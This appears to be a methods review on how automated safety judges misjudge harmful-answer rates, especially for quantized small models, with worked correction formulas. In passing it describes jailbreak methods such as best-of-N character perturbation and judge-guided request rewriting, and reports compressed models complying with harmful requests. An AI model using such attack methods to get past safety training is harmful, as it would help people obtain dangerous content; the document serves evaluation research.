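Judges make mistakes on coherent answers too. One person read 56 answers that Llama Guard had judged unsafe in an earlier run of the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, and found 39 harmful, 9 off topic, 7 refusals and 1 degenerate. *GuidedBench* (2025) lists several causes of false positives, including answers that agree and then refuse, repeat the request or misunderstand it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the HarmBench classifier's false positive rate depends on the judged model and was 43% for one with special safety training. That rate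 may have causes other than broken text.

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model judges tended to overrate the harm of empty promises to help, even when instructed to treat such answers as harmless. The study used over 3,500 pairs of requests and answers. Each harmful request came with several harmful answers and eight harmless ones, which were safe, irrelevant or useless. ROUGE and METEOR, two older measures that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, ranked the answers better than the language models did. However, they need a harmful reference answer for every request, which most studies don't have.

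### A test on very small models

The most direct test of judges on weak models' output comes from Abbas et al. They had eight models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, answer 520 harmful instructions at three bit widths. Each answer could have at most 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Two of the researchers' colleagues then labelled 100 answers, 90 of them to harmful instructions. The labellers saw only the request and the answer, worked independently and resolved their disagreements afterwards.

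The table gives results for the answers to harmful instructions, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Harm" includes partial compliance. WildGuard judged only 86 of the 90 answers because the other four came from an extra run that it did not cover.

| Judge | Target | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Refusal | 33% (21–48) | 68% (47–84) |
| Corrected keyword list | Refusal | 80% (66–89) | 80% (66–89) |
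| WildGuard, 7B | Refusal | 95% (84–99) | 83% (70–91) |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | Harm | 57% (39–73) | 48% (33–65) |
| WildGuard, 7B | Harm | 82% (63–92) | 79% (60–90) |

The published percentages imply that 27 of the 86 answers that both guard models judged were harmful. WildGuard found 22 of them and wrongly flagged 6 other answers. Llama Guard found 15, missed 12, and wrongly flagged 15 others, so half of its flags were wrong.

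The gap in recall may not be statistically significant. WildGuard found seven more harmful answers than Llama Guard, but the published figures don't include how many only Llama Guard found. Depending on that number, McNemar's test gives a p-value from 0.016 to 0.14.

The error rates don't apply to ordinary output from these models, because the researchers over-sampled hard cases. The labels are also uncertain. The annotators' initial kappa was low, at 0.380 for the codebook's four classes and 0.425 for the simpler question of whether an answer was a refusal. The intervals in the table do not account for this disagreement.

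The test also does not show that WildGuard did better because of its size, because the two guard models differ in their training data and definitions of harm as well. To isolate the effect of size, a study would need to run two sizes of one guard model on the same answers. This study compressed only the models being judged, not the judges.

The test doesn't isolate incoherence either. The percentages imply that the 90 answers included 45 refusals, 28 harmful answers and 17 that were neither. Garbled text would fall into this last group, but so would harmless advice and answers to a different question. From the labels, the researchers estimated rates of 63.6% for refusals and 28.0% for harmful answers across all the 16-bit originals, which leaves about 8% that were neither.

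A study that counts only refusals would treat that 8% as compliance. The error could be much larger for the weakest models. SmolLM2-135M, which the researchers describe as a weak general assistant, refused only 4.8% of the harmful instructions at 16-bit precision. By that measure it complied with about 95% of them, whether or not its answers made sense. These errors can also distort the measured effect of quantization.

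The 64-token limit had little effect on refusals. The researchers regenerated the two largest models' answers with a 256-token limit, at 16 and 4 bits. For each model and bit width, at most 3 of the 520 keyword labels changed, all to refusal. But smaller models may ramble longer before they refuse, and a keyword list can't detect harmful details that appear after the 64th token.

### What a two-way label hides

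A judge with only two labels has to put incoherent text under one of them. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) added a third label, "invalid", for answers that don't form a natural sentence or are unrelated to the request. They compressed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite label the answers to 315 harmful requests in each of three languages, with three runs per request.

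| Judged model and language | Version | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, English | 16-bit original | 92.9% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 7B, English | SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 16-bit original | 31.9% | 21.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | GPTQ, 4-bit | 15.3% | 15.2% | 68.8% |

SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, broke Gemma 7B. The researchers point to a known problem with sudden large activations in models of this design. The method hardly changed the other two models' results in English, so 8-bit rounding alone does not explain the failure.

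The broken model gave no unsafe answers, but its safe share also fell to zero. The paper's main table gives only the safe share, so someone reading just that table could easily conclude that the model now complies with everything.

On two other sets of harmful requests, the researchers used classifiers with only two labels. With both, the broken model's attack success rate was 100%, up from 5.4% and 9.3% for the original. One was the HarmBench classifier, whose instructions exclude vague or very short instances of harm. The paper does not explain this result. The requests were different, and for the HarmBench test the researchers tried 49 generation settings and kept the answer that a scoring model rated worst. Even so, a model that gave almost no valid answers on one set of requests is unlikely to have given harmful answers to every request in two others. On ordinary instructions, its win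 rate against an older model's answers fell from 60.2% to 0.2%, which also points to a general failure. Al Hakim and colleagues left this version out of their later analysis.

The Arabic results are harder to interpret because many of the original Llama model's answers were already invalid. After compression with GPTQ, the safe share fell by half, which suggests a less safe model, but the unsafe share also fell, from 21.4% to 15.2%, which suggests the opposite. Among valid answers, the unsafe share rose from 40% to 50%, but this comparison is also weak because the requests that received valid answers may differ between the two versions. Including the invalid share in the table lets readers see why the figures conflict.

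Larger models can also produce incoherent output. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent each model 90 requests, 100 times each, and used GPT-4o mini to label the answers. GPT-4o mini labelled 6.1% of the answers from gpt-oss 20B as gibberish, but none from Gemma 3N, a smaller model. The label also covers cut-off sentences that don't form a coherent thought, so a token limit may explain some of the 6.1%.

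The comparison between Gemma and gpt-oss depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If only harmful answers count, Gemma fails 4.25 times as often as gpt-oss. The ratio rises to 11.4 when answers that neither refuse nor give harmful instructions also count, because Gemma wrote many of them. It falls to 2.5 when gibberish counts as well. Gemma does worse under all three definitions, but the choice of definition could easily reverse the ranking of two models with closer results.

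### Willingness and usable content

Judges and codebooks also differ on whether an answer must be useful to count as harmful. Suppose a user asks how to steal a locked bicycle, and a small model replies: "Sure, here is how to take the bicycle. First the lock is the bicycle. Then open the first and take the then."

The bicycle answer is a failure under a definition based on willingness, because the model agrees to help and never refuses. One of the grading prompts Yang and colleagues compare counts an answer as harmless only if it "does not entertain the malicious intent". Broadwater's rubric requires an explicit refusal before an answer to a harmful request can count as safe, although it would probably classify the bicycle answer as gibberish. Schwinn and colleagues' raters also judged whether a model had complied, not whether its instructions would work.

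The bicycle answer is harmless under a definition based on usable content. StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, has a judge decide whether an answer is a refusal and rate how specific and convincing it is. Refusals score 0, as do answers with the lowest rating on both scales, and the bicycle answer would deserve those ratings. Yang and colleagues require a harmful answer to be unsafe, relevant and useful, and the bicycle answer is not useful.

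Willingness is the better measure of whether a model's safety training still works, while usable content better measures how much damage the answers could do. A willing model that can't explain how to steal a bicycle today may manage it with a clearer request or after an upgrade. The two measures differ most for weak models, which may be willing to help but unable to. If a model gets worse at everything, its score for usable harm can improve even though it refuses no more often than before.

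A study can report both whether answers are usable and whether the model was willing to give them, as long as it keeps the two measures separate. If human raters score usability while the judge scores willingness, every willing but useless answer will look like a false positive.

### A procedure for weak models

Incoherent text needs its own check before the safety judge sees it.

1. Record why each answer ended. If many answers reached the token limit, generate a sample again with a longer limit and count how many labels change, for harm as well as refusal.

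2. Screen for loops with a simple rule, such as the one Wolf and colleagues used. The garbled bank email from the start, "Dear customer customer your account account is the bank please the password", has 9 distinct words out of 12, or 75%, so it passes. If the model repeats the line five times, only 9 of 60 words are distinct, or 15%, and the rule catches it. The rule therefore finds loops but can miss word salad. It would also call "I can't" degenerate for having fewer than three words, and it can fail on languages such as Chinese that don't put spaces between words. Very short answers need a separate check for refusal.

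3. Use a language model to look for word salad. König and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 only the answer and asked whether it was clean or gibberish. Leaving out the request prevents a harmful subject from influencing this verdict. But a fluent answer to the wrong question will pass, so a judge that also sees the request has to check whether the answer is relevant.

4. Give every answer one of four labels: refusal, harmful, harmless or incoherent. Fluent answers that are off the subject usually belong under harmless. If a broken answer contains a readable passage that someone could use to cause harm, label it harmful. Broadwater had a separate label for text that was both incoherent and harmful, but such answers were rare.

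5. Report all four shares, and keep the incoherent answers in the total. Suppose a model gives 500 refusals, 150 harmful answers, 150 harmless ones and 200 incoherent ones. Its harmful share is 15% of all answers, or 18.75% of the coherent ones. A count of everything except refusals would give 50%. A guard model that labelled every coherent answer correctly but flagged 73% of the incoherent ones would give 29.6%, nearly twice the true share.

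6. Hand-label a sample from each weak model at each bit width. Include answers that the screen removed as well as some that it passed, and let the raters choose "incoherent". If raters find nothing harmful in 50 of the removed answers, the true share among them could still be as high as about 6%. For a model that produces a lot of broken text, it is worth labelling more.

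## How judge errors change a study's results

Most safety studies compare two rates, such as the share of harmful answers before and after compression, or under two attacks. If a judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, a real difference looks smaller than it is. If it makes more errors in one condition, it can create a difference where none exists, or hide or reverse a real one.

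### From the true rate to the measured rate

The answers that a judge flags are a mixture of harmful ones it has caught and harmless ones it has wrongly flagged. Let *p* be the true share of harmful answers, *s* the judge's recall and *c* its specificity. The harmful answers it catches make up *s·p* of the total. The harmless answers make up 1 − *p* of the total, and the judge flags a share 1 − *c* of them. The measured rate *m* is therefore

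m = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

With a recall of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and a true rate of 10%, the measured rate is 0.09 + 0.045, or 13.5%, as in the example of 1,000 answers at the start.

A model that never gives a harmful answer would still score 5% with this judge, because the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. True rates of 0.1% and 1% would be measured as 5.1% and 5.9%, so a tenfold difference between two very safe models would almost disappear. False positives and misses cancel out when a third of the answers are harmful. Below that share, the measured rate is too high, and above it, the measured rate is too low.

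### Equal and unequal errors

Now take two conditions, such as a 16-bit original and its 4-bit version, and number them 1 and 2. The measured rate in condition 2 is what the judge would have reported with its old error rates, plus whatever the new error rates add. Subtracting the measured rate in condition 1 gives the form that Abbas and colleagues use:

m₂ − m₁ = (s₁ + c₁ − 1)(p₂ − p₁) + (s₂ − s₁)p₂ − (c₂ − c₁)(1 − p₂)

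The first term is the real change multiplied by a number no greater than 1. The other two terms come from changes in the judge's recall and specificity, and both are zero if neither differs between the two conditions.

In the table, the judge always has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in the first condition.

| Recall and specificity in condition 2 | True rates | Measured rates |
|---|---|---|
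| 0.90 and 0.95 (unchanged) | 10% → 20% | 13.5% → 22.0% |
| 0.90 and 0.88 | 10% → 10% | 13.5% → 19.8% |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 20% → 10% | 22.0% → 22.5% |
| 0.50 and 0.95 | 10% → 20% | 13.5% → 14.0% |

In the first row, equal errors shrink a 10-point rise to 8.5 points. They can't reverse it as long as the judge is better than chance, meaning its recall and specificity add up to more than 1. But the smaller difference is harder to detect, and a study would need about 60% more answers than with a perfect judge to have the same chance of finding it.

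The other rows show unequal errors. In the second, only the judge's specificity changes, yet the study reports a rise of 6.3 points. In the third, harm halves, but the study reports a slight increase. In the last, harm doubles, but the study reports almost no change.

Unequal errors are a realistic concern when the judged model is compressed. Wolf and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 73% of degenerate answers. If compression makes a tenth of a model's harmless answers degenerate, and the judge flags 73% of those and 5% of the rest, the judge's specificity falls from 0.95 to about 0.88, as in the second row.

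The formula multiplies a change in recall by the share of harmful answers and a change in specificity by the share of harmless ones, so which errors matter most depends on how common harmful answers are. When 10% of answers are harmful, losing 10 points of recall lowers the measured rate by 1 point, but losing 10 points of specificity raises it by 9. False positives therefore matter most in studies of ordinary use, where few answers are harmful, while misses matter more in studies of attacks that succeed on most requests.

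### A measured rise that was nearly twice the real one

Unequal judge errors had a large effect in *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether office assistants become less safe when they keep notes from earlier tasks. An assistant with such notes might, for example, put one patient's details into a reply to another patient. The researchers generated each answer twice, with and without the notes, and had Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge both versions. A human annotator then labelled 855 of these pairs.

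| | Without memory | With memory | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the annotator | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) | +11.0 points |
| Flagged by the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) | +20.2 points |
| Judge's recall | 79 of 83 (95.2%) | 175 of 177 (98.9%) | +3.7 points |
| Judge's specificity | 737 of 772 (95.5%) | 566 of 678 (83.5%) | −12.0 points |

Memory made unsafe answers more common, but the judge's errors nearly doubled the measured effect. According to the difference formula, the real change accounts for about 10 of the 20.2 points. The drop in specificity adds 9.5, and the slightly higher recall adds the remaining 0.8.

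The judge's mistakes help explain why its specificity fell. In one case, a student asked about graduating, the assistant confirmed details from the student's own record, and the judge labeled this a breach of confidentiality. In another, the judge flagged an answer for revealing information about a patient. The patient's lab results were in the retrieved notes, but the answer never mentioned the patient. Mistakes like these are much less likely when the assistant has no notes to use.

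The size of the distortion varied between the three sets of emails. On 186 pairs of real emails from Enron, the judge made no false positives without memory and two with it. On 252 pairs of invented emails to a university registrar, its false positives rose from 3 to 58. The published rates for that set imply a true rise of about 11 points and a measured rise of about 33.

The study's main measure counts a failure as caused by memory if the judge flags the answer with memory but passes the one without, and the unsafe content matches something in the notes. The automated labels included all 81 cases the annotator found, plus 80 the annotator rejected. This doubled the rate, even though the labels agreed with the annotator on 90.6% of pairs.

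Al-Tawaha and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are upper bounds. They argue that the rates still truly rise as memory grows, because none of the judge's mistakes depends on how much the assistant has stored. That may be right, but their appendix on the judge breaks errors down by dataset and type of violation, not by amount of memory. The judge's false positive rate rose from 4.5% with no memory to 16.5% with some, so it could also rise as memory grows. Labelling the same number of answers at each memory length would show whether it does.

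The study was not about compressing either the judge or the judged model. Its judge was a large commercial model, so large judges can make unequal errors too. But the labels came from a single annotator, so some of the apparent mistakes may be the annotator's.

### The effect of 4-bit compression on small models

The table shows, in percentage points, how 4-bit compression of the judged models changed their shares of refusals and harmful answers in the study by Abbas and colleagues. Each figure covers eight models and 4,160 answers at each bit width. The last two rows use the human labels to adjust the automated ones, with 95% intervals in brackets.

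| Method | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected keyword list | −4.7 | – |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | – | +3.5 |
| WildGuard, 7B | −4.2 | +3.9 |
| Human-calibrated, using Llama Guard | −3.6 (−4.4 to −2.8) | +2.6 (+1.7 to +3.5) |
| Human-calibrated, using WildGuard | −3.9 (−4.3 to −3.5) | +3.0 (+2.2 to +3.7) |

All the methods show that 4-bit models refuse less or give more harmful answers, but the size of the change varies by method. A researcher who treated every lost refusal as a harmful answer would report an increase of 4.7 points, whereas the calibrated estimates are 2.6 and 3.0.

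With the Llama Guard calibration, the 4.7-point drop in refusals divides into three parts. About 2.6 points became harmful answers, and another 1.0 became answers that neither refused nor did harm, such as harmless advice. The remaining 1.1 points were answers that people would still call refusals but the keyword list no longer recognised. Equal error rates at both bit widths can only shrink the measured difference, so if the calibrated drop of 3.6 points is right, the keyword list's error rates must have differed between the two bit widths.

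To calculate the calibrated figures, Abbas and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups by their two automated labels and assumed that the share of harmful answers within each group was the same at every bit width. If the share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits than at 16 bits in every group, the estimated increase in harm would vanish. If it were 2.6 points higher, the increase would double. The estimated difference in the 51 human-labelled answers from those two bit widths is 4.9 points, with an interval from −23.1 to 31.0, which is too wide to rule out either possibility. The intervals in the table are narrow because they don't include uncertainty about this assumption.

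The evidence that harm really increased therefore comes partly from agreement between different kinds of judge. WildGuard and the corrected keyword list agreed on the direction of the change in refusals for all eight models. Llama Guard agreed with the list for six, and for the other two both changes were at most 1.2 points. This agreement is decent evidence of the direction, but it doesn't show whether the increase is closer to 2 points or 4.

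### When each request gets many tries

A judge's false positives matter more when an attacker can try the same request several times. Researchers commonly count the attack as successful on that request if the judge flags any of the answers. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in *n* harmless answers is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

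| False positive rate per answer | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 50 and its errors are independent, an attack with 100 tries per request will appear to succeed on 87% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. If the judge instead wrongly flags every answer to 2% of requests and no others, the false success rate stays at 2% no matter how many answers the attacker draws. Real judges probably fall between these extremes. Their errors are not fully independent, since answers to the same request tend to resemble each other.

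Judge errors make it unfair to compare an attack that tries once with one that tries thousands of times. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, called best-of-N, makes random changes to the characters in a request and samples up to 10,000 answers. Another uses a judge's score to decide how to rewrite the request. The researchers note that both may find text that the judge wrongly labels harmful instead of text that is harmful. Human ratings showed no clear tendency for answers to become more harmful as the attacks progressed.

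To correct for this, they multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. In a hypothetical case, the judge's success rates are 80% for one attack and 50% for another, but its precision is 20% on the first and 60% on the second. The corrected rates are 16% and 30%, which reverses the order.

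Correcting the flagged share by multiplying it by precision leaves out the harmful answers that the judge missed. The result is *s·p*, the share of answers that are harmful and flagged, rather than *p*, the share that are harmful. In the example of 1,000 answers, 13.5% times a precision of 66.7% is 9%, but the true rate is 10%. The researchers couldn't estimate the missed share because people labelled only answers that the judge had flagged.

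A judge's failures to detect harmful answers affect some attacks more than others. If a judge has a recall of 80% and an attack produces one harmful answer, the judge misses the success 20% of the time. If the attack produces five harmful answers to the same request, the judge would miss all of them only about 0.03% of the time, assuming independent errors. Missed answers therefore tend to understate the success of attacks that try only once.

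Correcting the success rate with the judge's precision can also underestimate attacks that make many tries, because precision describes single answers while the success rate counts requests. At a precision of 20%, one flagged answer has a 20% chance of being harmful, but ten flagged answers to the same request would give an 89% chance that at least one is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

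*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computing an attacker needs to get a harmful answer. Its only judge was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general-purpose model, compressed to 4 bits. Each attack had up to ten tries per request and stopped at the first answer the judge flagged as harmful, so a false positive rate of 2% would produce a false success on as many as 18% of requests. The lowest success rate in the study's main results is 15%, and a false positive rate of about 1.6% would be enough to produce that rate without any real successes.

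One of the paper's examples looks like a false positive. The original request was for help downloading files from The Pirate Bay without getting caught. A second model rewrote the request after each failure, using the judge's verdict as feedback. By the tenth try, it had become a request for a guide to downloading and sharing open-source software. The target model gave ordinary advice, including a warning to avoid copyrighted material, and the judge labelled it unsafe. The judge received the rewritten request rather than the original, so it couldn't detect how much the request had changed.

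Where the paper gives the judge's prompt and scoring rules, it doesn't compare the judge's labels with human ones, and it lists the judge's reliability as a limitation. Its results may still be broadly right, but they aren't evidence that a 4-bit judge is good enough.

### Which results survive a change of judge

However, some studies have tried a second judge and found that their main conclusions held.

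Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested compressed versions of six judged models. The study flagged ten cases in which the quality of a model's writing held up after compression while its rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The first judge was Gemma 3 12B. Claude Sonnet 4 then relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them (kappa 0.873). Agreement was 98.0% on a test of social bias but only 73.8% on a test of truthfulness. The relabelling did not change any of the ten flagged cases.

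The first judge was probably compressed, because its 12 billion parameters would need about 24 GB of memory at 16 bits and the laptop's graphics processor had only 12 GB. However, the paper doesn't give the bit width, and the software may have kept part of the model in the laptop's ordinary memory. If the judge did run at 4 bits, the high agreement is encouraging for compressed judges, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compression because the two judges are different models.

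The ten unchanged cases may also be weaker evidence than they appear. One is a 3-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B whose refusals fell by 13.6 points, enough to pass the study's threshold of 10. But the first judge recorded no change in refusals larger than 8.2 points for any model in that format. The 13.6-point figure must have come from another measure, probably the study's phrase-matching detector, so how much the flagged cases depended on a judge is unclear. The first judge did record drops of up to 57 points in other formats, so the largest losses don't depend on phrase matching. Kadadekar used no human labels and notes that the two judges could share blind spots.

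*RAG-Safety-Bench*, which gives the models it tests documents to consult, also found similar broad trends with each of its three guard models. By the guards' majority vote, all five tested models gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained the harmful information and least often when the documents were irrelevant.

The results by type of harm depended much more on the judge. The table gives the share of answers that each judge flagged, averaged over all the judged models.

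| Type of harm | Llama Guard 3, 8B | ShieldGemma, 2B | WildGuard, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All types | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The overall rates are fairly close, but a researcher using only ShieldGemma would conclude that these models almost never help with fraud. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, so its low rate for fraud probably reflects its policies more than the models' behavior. The order of the categories also depends on the judge. Llama Guard flagged more answers about cyberattacks than about chemical weapons, while ShieldGemma flagged nearly eight times as many about chemical weapons as about cyberattacks.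 The study didn't check any of the judges' harm verdicts against human labels, so it can't show which judge's figures are most accurate.

Other results depend entirely on the scoring method. Abbas and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which compressing a model's working memory lowered its refusals according to a keyword list but not according to a classifier. In a test unrelated to safety, Abbas and colleagues measured how often a 1.7B model preferred a correct answer to a false one. With the same model and questions, 4-bit compression raised accuracy by 9.8 points, hardly changed it, or lowered it by as much as 13.6 points, depending on how they scored the model's choices.

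Together, these studies suggest that the direction of a large difference, averaged over many answers, usually stays the same when the judge changes. Absolute rates and comparisons between types of harm are much less stable. Rankings are unreliable when the systems' scores are close or when one attack gets many more tries than another. Small differences are also doubtful if one condition changes how the model writes.

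The difference formula gives a rough sense of how much to trust a result. If the true rate of harmful answers has not changed, the judge's false positive rate must have risen by the measured difference divided by the share of harmless answers. For WildGuard's 3.9-point increase in harmful answers after 4-bit compression, that rise would be about 5.4 points, since roughly 72% of the original answers were harmless. A rise of that size is quite possible, because the false positive rate in the memory study rose by 12 points between conditions. A 57-point drop in refusals is much harder to attribute to judge error, because the judge's error rates would have to change by at least 57 points.

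## Correcting a study's results for judge errors

A researcher can estimate the true share of harmful answers by combining a judge's flags with some human labels. Every such method relies on an assumption about the answers that people didn't label. If the assumption is wrong, the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one.

In this example, a judge flags 1,980 of 10,000 answers from a 4-bit model, a flag rate of 19.8%. The judge's recall is 0.90, its specificity is 0.88, and 10% of the answers are harmful, but at first the researcher knows only the flag rate.

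### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It rearranges the measured-rate formula to get the true rate *p* from the measured rate *m*, the recall *s* and the specificity *c*:

p = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example this is 0.078 / 0.78, or 10%.

The correction assumes that *s* and *c* describe the judge's errors on the answers being studied. Suppose the researcher had checked the judge only on the 16-bit original's answers, where its specificity was 0.95. The formula would then give 0.148 / 0.85, or 17.4%, instead of the true 10%. This error would also distort the comparison between the two models. If 10% of the original's answers were also harmful, the judge would flag 13.5% of them, and the correction would rightly return 10%. Both models would have the same rate of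 harmful answers, but the raw figures would show a rise of 6.3 percentage points and the corrected figures a rise of 7.4. A team makes a similar mistake if it measures the error rates of a 16-bit judge and uses them to correct results from the 4-bit version.

When harm is rare, an error in the specificity shifts the estimate far more than an error in the recall. Overstating the recall by the same seven points would have moved the estimate only from 10% to 9.2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern for a related method.

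The error rates are uncertain too, because they are estimated from a limited number of labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. With 500 randomly chosen labels, about 50 of them for harmful answers, the 95% margin in the example is about 3.8 points either way. With 250 harmful and 250 harmless answers, it would be 4.8 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the harmless answers and fewer of them would be labeled.

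### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference needs no separate estimates of the judge's recall and specificity. People label a random sample of the study's own answers, and the researcher adds the average difference between the labels (human minus judge) to the judge's rate of harmful answers on the rest.

In 500 random answers from the example, people would find about 5 misses and 54 false positives. The correction is (5 − 54) / 500, or −9.8 points, which lowers the estimate from 19.8% to 10.0%. The margin of error is about 3.0 points. But the 500 human labels alone would give 10% with a margin of 2.6 points, so using the judge has made the estimate less precise.

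This happens because the judge and the raters disagree on 59 answers, while only 50 are harmful. The average of the differences therefore varies more from sample to sample than the human rate does. If the judge's specificity were 0.95, there would be only 27 or 28 disagreements, and the margin would narrow to 2.1 points. As a rough rule, the plain method helps only if disagreements are rarer than harmful answers. At a prevalence of 1%, the judge would have to agree with people more than 99% of the time. Running the judge on a million answers instead of 10,000 would shrink the margin only from 3.0 points to 2.9.

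A weighted version, called PPI++, avoids this problem by using only part of the judge's information:

estimate = h + w × (m₁ − m₀)

Here *h* is the human rate in the labelled sample, *m₀* is the judge's rate in that sample, and *m₁* is its rate on the other answers. A weight *w* of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight. To obtain it, the harmful share of unflagged answers is subtracted from the harmful share of flagged answers, and the difference is multiplied by the fraction of answers left unlabelled. In the example, the best weight is (0.455 − 0.012) × 0.95, or about 0.42, and the margin falls to 2.2 points.

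The table applies their variance formulas to the example.

| Method | 100 labels | 500 labels | 2,000 labels | 500 labels, specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.9 points | ±2.6 | ±1.3 | ±2.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.2 | ±3.8 | ±2.1 | ±2.5 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±6.5 | ±3.0 | ±1.7 | ±2.1 |
| Weighted version | ±4.8 | ±2.2 | ±1.1 | ±1.8 |

Rogan-Gladen does worst in most columns, but it still works when the labelled set has a different share of harmful answers from the study, provided that the judge's recall and specificity are the same in both. Suppose the researcher labelled 250 harmful and 250 harmless answers. The judge would miss 25 and wrongly flag 30, so prediction-powered inference would subtract only one point and return 18.8%. Rogan-Gladen would still return 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the true rate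 was 50% and the rate in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%.

### How the corrections did in tests

Most published tests use judges that mark answers as correct or choose the better of two answers, but the same arithmetic applies to judges of harm. None of the tests described here was designed to study the effects of compressing the judge or the model it judges.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on 1,000 answers, with 200 human labels. Intervals based on the raw judge rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time.

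Chen, Lu and colleagues used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. They tested two judges on three pairs of models, with 10% of the human votes as labels. In three of the six cases, the raw judge's 90% interval never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. Rogan-Gladen intervals always did, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless. The weighted method gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, with close to the intended coverage. However, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula, so the judges seem to have saved no labelling. Both judges were weak, with recall and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is chance.

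How accurate a judge must be depends on how common harm is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive when the Rogan-Gladen correction, with unlimited judged answers, beats using the same human labels to estimate prevalence directly. If recall and specificity are equal, both must be at least 93% at a prevalence of 10%, and 99% at a prevalence of 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly finds that, in tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit, its correction beats direct human labelling only in some cases, typically when the judge has high recall and few false positives.

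In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. For a safety judge better than chance, the same limit applies when the judge disagrees with people at least as often as the model gives harmful answers. In the example, 500 labels plus the judge are equivalent to about 740 labels alone. If the judge's specificity were 0.95, they would be equivalent to about 1,060, just over double the original 500.

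To get more from few labels, Shen and colleagues estimate the harmful rate, the recall and the false positive rate together, and keep the latter two within ranges suggested by the labelled data. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, their method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. When labels were scarce, first grouping the answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by more than 30%. A 30% reduction is worthwhile because it is like having 1.4 times as many labels, but a 9% reduction is like having only about a tenth more. The method also adds a small bias, and grouping by confidence requires the judge's scores as well as its verdicts.

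The most worrying test result concerns borrowed error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
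| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

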